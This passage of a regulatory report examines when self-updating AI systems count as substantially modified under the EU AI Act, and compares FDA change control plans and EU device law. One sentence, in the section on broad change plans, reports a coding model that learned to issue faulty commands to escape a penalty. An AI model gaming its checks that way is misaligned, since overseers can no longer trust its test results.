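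The AI Act keeps the comparison with the initial assessment but departs from the other two criteria. A change can count as a substantial modification without raising the level of risk, because it only has to affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. Schnurr calls the definition direction-neutral, so a change that lowers the risk can also qualify. Under Article 43(4), a modified system needs a new assessment even if it stays with its current user, such as a hospital.

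Two parts of the Blue Guide would make the rule less burdensome. A manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unchanged, and may treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. But unlike the factory's press, which changes only when somebody works on it, the hospital's tool changes every night without anyone deciding that it should.

### The hiring tool

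Schnurr applies the definition to a fictional retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department later uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a function that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. Schnurr then describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether they are substantial too.

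In one case, the retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies. Schnurr finds the Act unclear on how far a purpose can expand within a single listed use such as recruitment. The wording favours treating the wider use as a modification, because the assessment covered ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and testing the tool on applicants for cashier jobs provides poor evidence of how it ranks accountants.

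In another case, the department regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts somewhat between demographic groups. Suppose the tool judged 80% of applicants correctly in each of two equally large groups before retraining, and now judges 84% correctly in one and 76% in the other. Overall accuracy is still 80%. A change record with only the overall figure would make the retraining look harmless, so anyone applying the legal test needs results for each group.

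The department might also use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This can change who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor foresaw that customers would use the settings, but it may not have assessed every combination. Its safest course would be to document the range it tested and block settings outside it.

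In Schnurr's last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and the change significantly affects accuracy. The exception in Article 43(4) fits this case poorly because the tool has not learned anything. Under Article 3(23), the vendor would have to show that it foresaw or planned the replacement, which is hard if the newer model did not exist at the time of the assessment.

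### A gradual decline

Someone can examine each of these changes as a single event, but a series of small updates is harder to judge. The hospital's tool, for example, had a sensitivity of 85% at its assessment and a documented floor of 82%, and each update might lower its sensitivity by 0.3 percentage points. One check could compare each version with the previous one and allow a loss of up to 0.5 points. Another could compare each version with the 82% floor.

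| Update | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 deteriorating patients | Check against previous version | Check against assessed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At assessment | 85.0% | 150 | – | – |
| 1 | 84.7% | 153 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 83.5% | 165 | Pass | Pass |
| 10 | 82.0% | 180 | Pass | Pass |
| 11 | 81.7% | 183 | Pass | Fail |
| 20 | 79.0% | 210 | Pass | Fail |

The comparison with the previous version would never stop the decline, because each update loses only 0.3 points. By the twentieth update, the tool misses 60 more patients per 1,000 than it did at its assessment, yet every entry in the change record is marked "pass". Cursor's rule for its coding model, which allows a release if nothing is significantly worse, would have the same weakness if "worse" meant worse than the previous version.

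For adaptive systems, the Act's wording supports the check against the floor, because the exception covers only changes the provider determined at the initial assessment. The eleventh update falls outside the plan. Releasing it anyway would be an unplanned change that affects compliance, and therefore a substantial modification. The supplier could avoid this by keeping the tenth version in use, if it had kept a copy.

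The law is less clear for a locked system with frequent small releases. Article 3(23) refers to "a change", and each release on its own may affect compliance too little to count. Schnurr suggests a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, and notes that this would mean extra work for providers. The table gives good reason to accept that work. The review could be a single comparison with the original test results every few months.

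Sensitivity is hard to measure accurately enough. If 50 patients deteriorate in a month, the measured sensitivity of a tool whose true sensitivity is 85% will fall between about 75% and 95% in most months, purely by chance. The supplier would need about 2,200 such patients to reduce the margin of error to 1.5 percentage points, which would take this hospital more than three and a half years. A nightly check on that night's patients would include far too few cases to be useful.

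Testing the tool on a fixed set of old cases solves part of the problem. If the set contains 2,000 past patients who deteriorated, a drop of 0.3 percentage points in the share of these cases the tool catches means six more missed cases. Because the patients are the same each time, the difference comes from the tool. But the set becomes outdated and can't show that the hospital has begun to admit different people.

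Live data reveals such shifts but is distorted in the same way as the refit. Of 200 patients who would deteriorate without help, a tool with 85% sensitivity catches 170 and misses 30. If staff prevent deterioration in half of those it catches, the hospital records 115 deteriorations, 85 of them after an alert. The measured sensitivity is then 74%, well below the floor, because the patients whom staff helped in time no longer count as cases the tool caught. A supplier that switched from old cases to live data halfway through the year could therefore record a large drop in sensitivity even though the tool performed as well as before.

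### The change records that the test needs

To decide whether the tool has undergone a substantial modification, an authority would first need the assessed baseline. The 85% figure means little without the test cases, alert threshold and definition of deterioration behind it. The authority would also need a record of every update, including those that seemed trivial, with the date, version and result on the same test. If the tool might treat groups of patients differently, the results would have to cover each group. Each record would also have to state whether the update stayed within the plan and who, or which automatic check, decided that.

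The Act supports much of this, but in separate provisions. Besides the plan and the test reports, Annex IV requires "a description of relevant changes made by the provider" over the system's lifecycle (point 6). This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a change record, and it covers more than the duty to describe planned changes. A supplier could still argue that the tool made the change, not the provider, but this argument is weak because the provider built the procedure and put it into service. A stronger argument is that an ordinary refit is not a relevant change, which might allow the supplier to describe a year of refits in one paragraph.

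Article 17 also requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for managing modifications. The draft logging standard's clause on events that may indicate a substantial modification could supply the entries. If a provider connected all these parts, an authority could find the eleventh update. It could also learn that the 3 March version had a sensitivity of, say, 84%, but not why one patient scored 0.68.

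### Four systems in one hospital

A system can also behave differently because another system has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where systems from four suppliers pass results to one another. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets its alert threshold by System A's risk class, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients. System D uses System C's results to help allocate beds.

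The supplier of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent set of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The supplier declared the update in advance, so the update alone is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk classes that Systems B and C receive no longer mean what they did when those systems were tested, and System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

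The invented warning tool could easily be System C. Suppose it raised an alert at 0.60 for high-risk patients and at 0.70 for everyone else. An elderly patient with a score of 0.68 would trigger an alert if System A rated that patient high-risk. If the recalibrated System A moved the patient to a lower class, the same score would no longer trigger one. The warning tool's change record would contain no relevant entry. An investigator would need the risk class the tool received and the version of System A that produced it.

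Schnurr asks how the law should locate a modification that arises only from the interaction, and who should be responsible for it. Article 25(4) might provide part of the answer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs. That works if System C's supplier bought System A as a component. If the hospital connected two finished products, the suppliers may have no contract with each other, and only the hospital may know that the systems are linked.

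### When the deployer changes the system

A hospital that modifies a system can take on far heavier duties. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must, where relevant, hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

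That list does not expressly include old logs or earlier versions. If the hospital became the provider in May, the supplier might hold the only records from March but no longer be the provider required to keep them. A hospital would be wise to demand copies in the contract. According to Schnurr, the Act also doesn't seem to require a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified the system, so the supplier might not know that its role had ended.

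It is much less obvious who makes the modification when the hospital only supplies the data. Suppose the hospital decides in April to record a patient as deteriorating only after a transfer to intensive care. Fewer cases count as deterioration, so the nightly refit lowers every patient's score and sensitivity falls below the floor. The hospital caused the fall but did not change the software, and the supplier designed the tool to learn from whatever the hospital records.

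Article 26(4), which the supplier could cite, makes deployers responsible for the relevance and representativeness of input data they control. This duty doesn't clearly cover the outcomes used in a refit, because those are training data, which the Act defines as data used to fit parameters. It defines input data separately, as the data from which a system produces an output.

It is more sensible to treat the supplier as still the provider, because it chose to let local data change the tool and could have built a check for sudden shifts in the number of recorded cases. Schnurr's retailer is in a weaker position when its own staff start the retraining, because they decide whether and when to change the tool. In either case, the change record has to show who started the update, where the data came from, and whether anyone had changed what the data meant.

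Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, included a similar exception but gave the deployer a larger role. The deployer or its contractor had to determine the change in advance, as part of the deployer's impact assessment. The change also had to result from the system's learning and appear in its technical documentation. This suits a hospital whose data is used to refit the system, because the hospital knows when it is about to change how it records data.

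The Colorado definition was narrower. It applied only to deliberate changes that created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, so a loss of sensitivity that harmed all patients equally would not have counted. The legislature has since postponed the law at least once, and the 2024 wording may not be current law.

### A plan that covers almost anything

A supplier that wants to avoid new assessments has an incentive to write a broad plan. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the first assessment. At the extreme, the plan could allow the tool to "update any component as needed to maintain performance", and the supplier would then treat every later change as planned.

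Such a plan should fail, because Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes and the recital requires an assessment of them, which is impossible if they could be anything. But where providers assess their own systems, as with hiring tools, nobody outside the company has to read the plan before the system goes on sale. For the hospital's tool, an outside body would normally examine the plan, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with a PCCP.

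A broad plan can be acceptable if it is strict about results. For example, it could let all 30 coefficients take any value but set a minimum sensitivity for each age group, a maximum number of false alarms, and a fixed set of test cases. This is probably the only workable kind of plan for a tool whose future parameters nobody can know, but it protects patients only against failures that the tests can detect. Cursor's model learned to issue faulty commands to escape a penalty, and a plan that covered only the quality of finished code might have allowed this.

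### An agent that writes its own memory

The exception is harder to apply when the parameters never change. For example, a recruiting agent might keep notes between sessions. After a manager rejects several applicants with career gaps, the agent writes down that the manager prefers unbroken employment. It reads the note before ranking the next group and gives lower ranks to people who took time off to raise children.

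The provider could argue that the system has not changed, because the note is input data, like an applicant's CV, and the agent is a locked system that has received a new document. The definition of input data is broad enough to make this argument plausible. If it succeeded, notes could never amount to a substantial modification, however many accumulated.

But the recital's explanation of learning does not mention parameters. An agent that ranks people differently because of notes it saved last week is automatically adapting how it carries out its function. Schnurr also says that changes outside the model, such as new data sources and revised standing instructions, can alter a system's risks. The better reading is therefore that the agent continues to learn. Its provider would have to describe in advance what the agent may save, and test it with both full and empty memory.

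A general-purpose assistant raises a further problem, because it may never have had a conformity assessment and so may have no assessed baseline to compare it with. In one of Schnurr's examples, human resources staff use such an assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. If it retains those comparisons and gradually begins to recommend candidates, it may have acquired a high-risk purpose without anyone having decided this. Under Article 25, whoever modifies a system's purpose becomes its provider, but Schnurr considers the rule a poor fit for a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

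### The missing guidelines

Schnurr wants the Commission's guidelines to settle many of these cases. He says they should give criteria for when a change affects compliance, with numerical thresholds where feasible, and distinguish between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and human oversight. He also asks for lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, like those in existing EU guidance on medical software, and for rules on expanded purposes, linked systems and agents.

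He argues that routine updates should stay outside the regime so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all CERRE members, were among those that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and companies like these would benefit from this approach. The argument is still sound where an update stays within tested limits. A hospital would be worse off if its supplier left a known fault in place to avoid the cost of an assessment.

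Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to develop them during 2026, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. The Commission's *Article 96* page shows a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap between the Act and product safety laws, but none for those on substantial modification.

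## Change plans approved in advance by the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given medical device makers detailed advice on writing a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), while the European Commission has not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification. The maker submits the plan with the device, and FDA must authorise the plan before the maker can use it.

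### The problem and the statute

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

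A maker needs a new submission to change a 510(k) device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model on new data can easily meet that test, so the maker may have to apply repeatedly for similar updates. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, note that approval has sometimes taken more than a year. Meanwhile, hospitals keep using the old version even if a better one is ready.

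In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change to a device needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. The device must stay within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device its maker compared it with. FDA may set performance requirements for the changes, prescribe labelling, and require the maker to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

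The section covers all medical devices, including those without software. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a presentation by an FDA official, called the section "self-executing", meaning that makers could already submit plans and the FDA could authorise them.

Section 515C also limits how far small losses in performance can accumulate from one product to the next. A company seeking clearance for a new device may compare it with a competitor's device that has a PCCP, but it must use the version that FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. If the hospital's warning tool had been cleared with a sensitivity of 85% and had fallen to 82% under its plan, a competitor would still have to compare its own tool with the 85% version.

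### From the discussion paper to the guidance

FDA first proposed PCCPs in a discussion paper in April 2019 and published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023. The final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), came out in December 2024. It is not binding, so a maker can take another approach that satisfies the law. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final text stayed close to the draft, and the most noteworthy change was a title that covered AI in general, not only machine learning. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory staff, also noted a new section on version control.

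On 18 August 2025 the agency reissued the guidance. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls the December text "initial guidance", although it was already final. The agency's page for the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), does not list any changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the reissued text's advice on the contents of a plan, labelling and quality systems, along with its flowchart and example scenarios. The December text already had all of these, so the reissue does not seem to have changed what makers have to do.

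FDA also seems to have edited the December text without changing its date. *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, has "gender" in its lists of patient characteristics where a file on FDA's website has "sex". Both are dated 4 December 2024.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists what the maker intends to change. FDA recommends that it contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These might include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting readings from another make of sensor, or improving performance for a group of patients already covered by the intended use. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device.

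One of FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the hospital's tool. Software in an intensive care unit reads heart and blood pressure signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without losing more than a stated amount of sensitivity. An update that meets that goal needs no new submission. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

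The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out the steps for making, testing and releasing each change. It covers four matters:

- **Data:** how the maker will collect new data and keep test patients separate from those used for training.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a retraining.
- **Performance:** which measures the maker will use, and what result a new version must achieve.
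- **Updates:** how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterward.

The performance tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original would catch a gradual decline. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the result and not releasing the change.

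A maker that departs from the protocol in its plan may need a new submission, even if the change itself was on the list. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing each patient's true condition), so it needs a new submission. The hospital's supplier could also need one if the hospital changed its definition of deterioration.

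In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. For each change, it compares the modified device with the original and explains how the tests control the risks. The maker also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes them all. For example, retraining the warning tool and connecting it to a new blood pressure monitor might each be harmless, but the retrained model might rely more on blood pressure and so magnify any error in the new monitor's readings.

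### Automatic and local changes

The FDA calls a change automatic if software carries it out, and manual if it involves human action, review or decision-making. A global change is the same on every device, while a local one can differ between hospitals or patients. The plan has to specify whether a change is automatic or manual, and whether it is global or local.

| | Same change everywhere | Different change at each site |
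|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | The supplier's staff approve a new version and send it to all hospitals | The supplier's staff refit the tool for one hospital and approve the result |
| **Automatic** | Software refits the tool on data from all hospitals and updates every copy | Each hospital's copy refits itself every night |

The invented tool is in the bottom right-hand corner, where a plan is hardest to write. FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes but warns that they add complexity. It suggests limiting what an update can do and advises makers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. Paulsen's presentation listed further points that FDA "would likely consider", including how specific the changes can be, how the maker will monitor performance across sites, and how it will update the labelling when nobody approves each change.

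None of the six examples in the 2024 guidance involves a device that retrains itself. The ventilator software comes closest, because its updates differ between sites, but the manufacturer retrains and tests the model before installing it.

Fibresolve, locked software that helps to diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has received a manual update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its performance in subgroups also had to be shown to be not inferior to the previous version's, and no patient could appear in both the training and the test data. A company can meet these requirements when it prepares one new version and has time to test it before release.

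### The records a plan requires

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has a title and version number, which FDA cites in its letter authorising the device, so an investigator can tell which plan applied on a given date. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, and FDA recommends including a summary of the changes and, where practical, a marked-up copy of the plan.

For each change under the plan, the maker should produce the information it would otherwise have sent to FDA and keep it in its quality system, the procedures and records it uses to control design and production. These files should describe the change and include the analysis showing that it fits the plan, along with the test results. FDA might not see them until it inspects the company or receives another application for the device. That application needs only a summary of the earlier changes, and FDA does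 not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

The amount of documentation the warning tool needs depends on what counts as one change. If each nightly refit counts, the supplier has to create 365 sets of test results a year, which is realistic only if software produces them. If nightly refitting as a whole counts as one change, the supplier could document it once. The guidance does not settle this, although its advice to record failures would make little sense unless the supplier tested the individual versions.

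The rules for these files changed on 2 February 2026. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that the new regulation incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for medical devices, and adds some FDA-specific requirements. The 2024 guidance still refers to documents from the old rules, such as the device master record, in which makers had to document changes and approvals. The old rules also required makers to keep records for the device's expected life and at least two years after its release. FDA considers the old and new requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar.

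Hospitals get some information through the labelling, which for software includes instructions and release notes. FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). As changes take effect, the labelling should also describe them, the data behind them and the device's current performance. It should match the version available to the user, including any changes specific to one site. If a device must carry a unique device identifier, each new version needs a new one. A tool refitted daily would therefore need a new identifier every day if each refit counted as a new version.

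An appendix to the guidance lists questions for makers to consider, and two of them are directly relevant to the March complaint. The first is how users will see version information when they look at the device's outputs. If the supplier displayed the date of the last refit beside every score and the hospital saved the display, the hospital could match the 0.68 to the version that produced it. The second is whether the maker has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. A supplier that can do this must have kept at least one old set of parameters, but the guidance does not expressly call for keeping them all.

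Another question in the appendix is whether the maker will rerun old patient data on an updated model and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences. Rerunning the March patient's data could show that a later version would have raised an alert.

If a maker departs from its change plan, FDA generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded. This makes the device illegal to sell across state lines, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

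### A plan for the hospital's tool

If the invented hospital were in the United States, its supplier might propose the following plan. A real one would be much longer.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Software refits the tool's 30 coefficients each night on this hospital's last 24 months of data. The list of vital signs, the alert threshold of 0.70 and the definition of deterioration stay fixed. |
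| Modification protocol: test | Each new version scores a set of patients that no refit has used. It must catch at least 82% of those who deteriorated, against 85% for the original. It may raise false alarms for no more than 12% of the others, against 10% for the original. |
| Modification protocol: release | A version that passes goes into use at once, and its date appears beside every score. If it fails, the previous version stays in use, and the software saves the result and notifies the supplier. |
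| Impact assessment | The tool may adapt better to local patients. It may also learn from faulty records, or lower its scores because staff treated patients successfully after an alert. |

The plan's value depends on how many test patients deteriorated. If 40 did in the past month, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a result) is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 40, or about 5.6 percentage points. A drop from 85% to 82% amounts to about one more missed patient out of 40, which could easily happen by chance.

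To bring the standard error down to one percentage point, the supplier needs data from 1,275 patients who deteriorated. The next table shows how often a version would pass the 82% rule with each number of cases. With 40 cases, a version must catch at least 33 to pass.

| True sensitivity of the new version | Chance of passing with 40 cases | Chance of passing with 1,275 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 76% | Over 99% |
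| 82% | 57% | 50% |
| 79% | 38% | Under 1% |
| 75% | 18% | Almost zero |

With 40 cases, the rule rejects about a quarter of the versions that are as good as the original and accepts more than a third of those that are six points worse. Repeating the test makes a bad version more likely to pass. If the tool's true sensitivity stayed at 79% and the supplier tested it on 40 new cases each month, the tool would have about a 91% chance of passing at least once in five months.

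The supplier could set a stricter rule by requiring statistical evidence that sensitivity is at least 82%. This is closer to FDA's intensive care example, in which the maker must show that the new version is not worse than the original by more than a fixed margin. If the risk of accepting a version with a true sensitivity of exactly 82% is capped at the usual 2.5%, the tool would have to catch at least 38 of the 40 patients. A good update with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass that test only about 5% of the time, compared with about 81% if the test used 1,275 cases.

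Running the old and new versions on the same patients reduces the sampling error of the comparison. Suppose 4% of cases are caught only by the original version and 1% only by the new one, a net loss of three percentage points. With 40 cases, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, larger than the loss itself. With 1,275 cases, it falls to 0.6 points, which is small enough to show the loss clearly.

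False alarms are much easier to measure because most patients don't deteriorate. If the month's test set includes 1,000 patients who don't deteriorate and 10% of them trigger an alarm, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is just under one percentage point. The supplier would therefore have good evidence each month about whether its updates were burdening nurses with false alarms, but very little about whether they were causing the system to miss deteriorating patients.

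### What the numbers mean for nightly local updates

At 40 test cases a month, one hospital would need almost 32 months to collect 1,275, and the tool would refit itself about 970 times in that period. Reserving those cases for testing would also exclude the most useful cases from the data used for refitting.

A fixed set of old cases would make a nightly test possible, but testing against the same cases 365 times a year will tend to favour versions that happen to suit those patients. FDA asks makers how they will prevent this bias when they reuse test data. The supplier could limit it by keeping a second set for occasional checks and replacing old cases with new ones.

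The supplier could also combine data from different hospitals. If 32 hospitals each contributed 40 cases a month, it would have 1,280. That would be a good test of a version they all used. But when every hospital has its own version, the result describes only the average. If sensitivity were 85.5% at 31 hospitals and 70% at the other, the average would still be 85%.

Limits on the parameters offer more protection. The plan could limit how far each coefficient could move from its authorised value. For a simple regression, the supplier could then calculate, before the first refit, the lowest score that any permitted version could give each of 1,275 past patients who deteriorated. If at least 82% of these lowest scores were 0.70 or more, every permitted version would meet the minimum on those patients.

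The limits might have to be so narrow that the tool could hardly adapt. Like any test on old cases, the calculation could also miss a change in the hospital's patients, and it would be much harder to do for a large neural network. Still, this approach is a better basis for nightly updates than a test on 40 patients. A supplier that wanted larger changes could make them less often, after its staff had reviewed enough evidence.

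### How many companies use the plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) uses FDA databases to examine AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had an authorised change plan. FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023.

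The team also checked whether the information on each plan covered the main elements:

| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures cover only what appears in FDA's public documents. An element missing from those documents may still be in the plan the agency reviewed, since makers can withhold trade secrets. But a hospital choosing between two products may have only the public version, which was incomplete for more than a quarter of the plans.

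Among devices with a notification plan, 70% had plans that included changes to labelling or instructions, 33% notices in the software itself, 30% direct contact with users, and 18% release notes. Some plans included more than one method. Makers planned notices in the software less often than labelling changes, although a nurse at the bedside is more likely to see a notice on the screen than a revised manual.

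Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found the process generally accessible to companies with different levels of experience and concluded that other barriers remain unidentified. Timing may be part of the explanation, because most of the study period came before the final guidance of December 2024. Some makers may also plan only minor changes, which need no new submission. Companies with approved plans may not have updated their devices, since FDA does not require them to use the plans.

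### Whether FDA has authorised an adaptive device

In December 2024 Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that all AI devices on the US market were locked. There is no clear public sign that this has changed. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that total does not separate adaptive devices from locked ones.

News reports can blur the difference. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) describes GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines tumours and healthy organs before radiotherapy. FDA cleared it with a PCCP, and according to the article, the company can deploy future model updates automatically. But the article also describes the developer improving and validating the models. The product is therefore self-updating in much the same sense as a phone that installs a new operating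 system overnight, whereas the hospital's tool produces the new version itself.

FDA's guidance on managing AI devices from design through use is also unsettled. The agency published a draft in January 2025. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, from FDA's device centre, put the final version on the second of two priority lists and guidance on PCCPs for all medical devices on the first. That fiscal year ended in September 2026, and there is no clear sign that FDA has finalised the draft.

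FDA is still considering how to check devices after release. In September 2025 it asked for comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Congress has since told the agency to report on any new legal powers it needs to oversee the devices' performance and patient safety after deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some stakeholders want FDA to have more authority, while others think its current powers are enough.

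## Medical device rules in Europe and other countries

A supplier to an EU hospital can't apply for a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) under device law, as it could in the United States. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, has no express procedure for approving a list of future changes together with the device. The supplier must decide whether each update needs an outside body's approval and keep records that justify the decision.

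### The records that device law requires

The regulation divides devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Devices in the top three classes need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The warning tool would probably be in class IIb or III, because it monitors vital signs and a missed warning can be fatal.

The supplier's technical documentation must describe the software, its architecture, how it processes data and how the supplier controls risks. It must also include clinical evidence, such as a study showing that the tool catches 85% of deteriorating patients.

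A notified body doesn't necessarily read the file for every product. For class IIb, it must assess at least one representative device from each group of similar devices before it issues a certificate. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities meet under a Commission chair, expects the same sampling to apply to the documents the AI Act requires. It explains this in MDCG 2025-6, a set of answers on how the two laws fit together (MDCG, 2025). If the supplier sold five similar monitoring tools, the notified body might certify the group without reading the refitting plan for this one.

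Once the device is on sale, the maker must collect and analyse data on its performance, report serious incidents to the authorities and correct faults. For a class IIb or III device, it must also write a safety update report at least once a year. A yearly report would cover 365 refits of the tool, and a month of low sensitivity might not show in a single figure for the year.

Makers must also inform the notified body of any plan for substantial changes to their quality management system or range of devices, under a rule quoted in OpenRegulatory's *How should substantial and significant changes be reported to notified bodies* (2025). Another rule, which appears in Johner Institute's *Design Change*, requires the notified body to approve changes to an approved device that "could affect the safety and performance of the device". A nightly refit is meant to affect performance, so it easily meets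 that description. But this rule refers to the body that certified the device's own technical documentation, and a class IIb tool that the notified body didn't sample may have no certificate for its documentation.

Every device also carries a unique device identifier, and one part of it, the UDI-DI, identifies the model. According to the regulation, as quoted by Johner Institute, software needs a new UDI-DI whenever a modification changes its original performance, safety, intended use or the interpretation of data. The regulation gives new or modified algorithms as an example. Smaller revisions, such as bug fixes, change only the part of the identifier that shows the version. An investigator can find out which version was running on 3 March if the supplier treats refits as small revisions and gives each one a version number. If the supplier doesn't treat refits as revisions, the identifier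 will be the same in March and November.

### When a software change is significant

The regulation gives few examples of significant changes. MDCG's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), numbered MDCG 2020-3, gives many more, but formally it covers only "legacy devices", which makers may keep selling under older certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028 if they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. After a significant change, the maker needs a certificate under the current regulation to sell the changed device. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the national authorities distinguish minor changes from significant ones.

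| Not significant | Significant |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error so that the device meets its original specification again | Changing an algorithm in a way that affects how the device works and may alter diagnosis or therapy |
| Installing a routine update of Windows, iOS or Android | Moving from Linux to Windows, or from Windows 10 to 11, if the device software has to change |
| Letting staff choose between existing units on a blood oxygen monitor | Presenting medical data in a new format or unit |
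| Adding a red light to an audible alarm | Silencing, removing or adding an alarm system |
| Restricting the device to fewer patients | Extending it to a new group of patients |

The examples on the left hold only if the change doesn't worsen the balance between risk and benefit. The guidance also classes a change as significant if it affects how users read or interpret data in a way that may alter treatment. For example, the supplier might replace a patient's risk score with their percentile rank on the ward. A nurse could then read "68" as a 68% risk when it meant that the patient was sicker than 68% of the others, and make the wrong decision even though the model had not changed.

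The nightly refit is harder to classify. It changes the tool's 30 coefficients but not its formula, so the supplier could argue that the algorithm stays the same. However, the same readings scored 0.68 in March and 0.74 in June, which leads to different care. The guidance covers changes that may alter therapy, so at least some refits would probably count as significant changes.

The supplier's best reply is that a refit corrects drift and so restores the device to its original specification, much like a bug fix. This argument holds if the specification sets a level of calibration and the refit brings the tool back to it. The argument is weaker if the specification lists the coefficients, because the software then had no error to correct. Either way, the supplier would have to show what the specification contained and how the tool performed before and after the refit.

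Whether a change is significant can depend on the reason for it as well as its content. The guidance lists changes to the handling of an alarm situation as significant, so lowering the alert threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 could count. But if the supplier proposed the lower threshold as a corrective action after several missed patients, and the national authority assessed and accepted it, the change would normally not be significant. A record of only the old and new thresholds would not show whether this exception applied.

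Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) puts the burden of proof on the maker, which must document why a change isn't significant and show its reasoning to an authority on request. A notified body may confirm the maker's conclusion in writing. The maker should number these letters and submit them with the certificate when an authority asks for the certificate. For a device with two updates a year, the letters would give a good history of the design. A notified body wouldn't write a letter every time a model is refitted, so the maker would have to ask it to consider the refitting procedure as a whole.

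The guidance may also weaken the argument that a tool sold before August 2028 stays exempt from the AI Act because its refitting procedure never changes. If a court followed MDCG's examples, the tool could lose its exemption at the first refit that might alter treatment. The court wouldn't have to follow them, since they were written for a different law with a different purpose.

### One device under two laws

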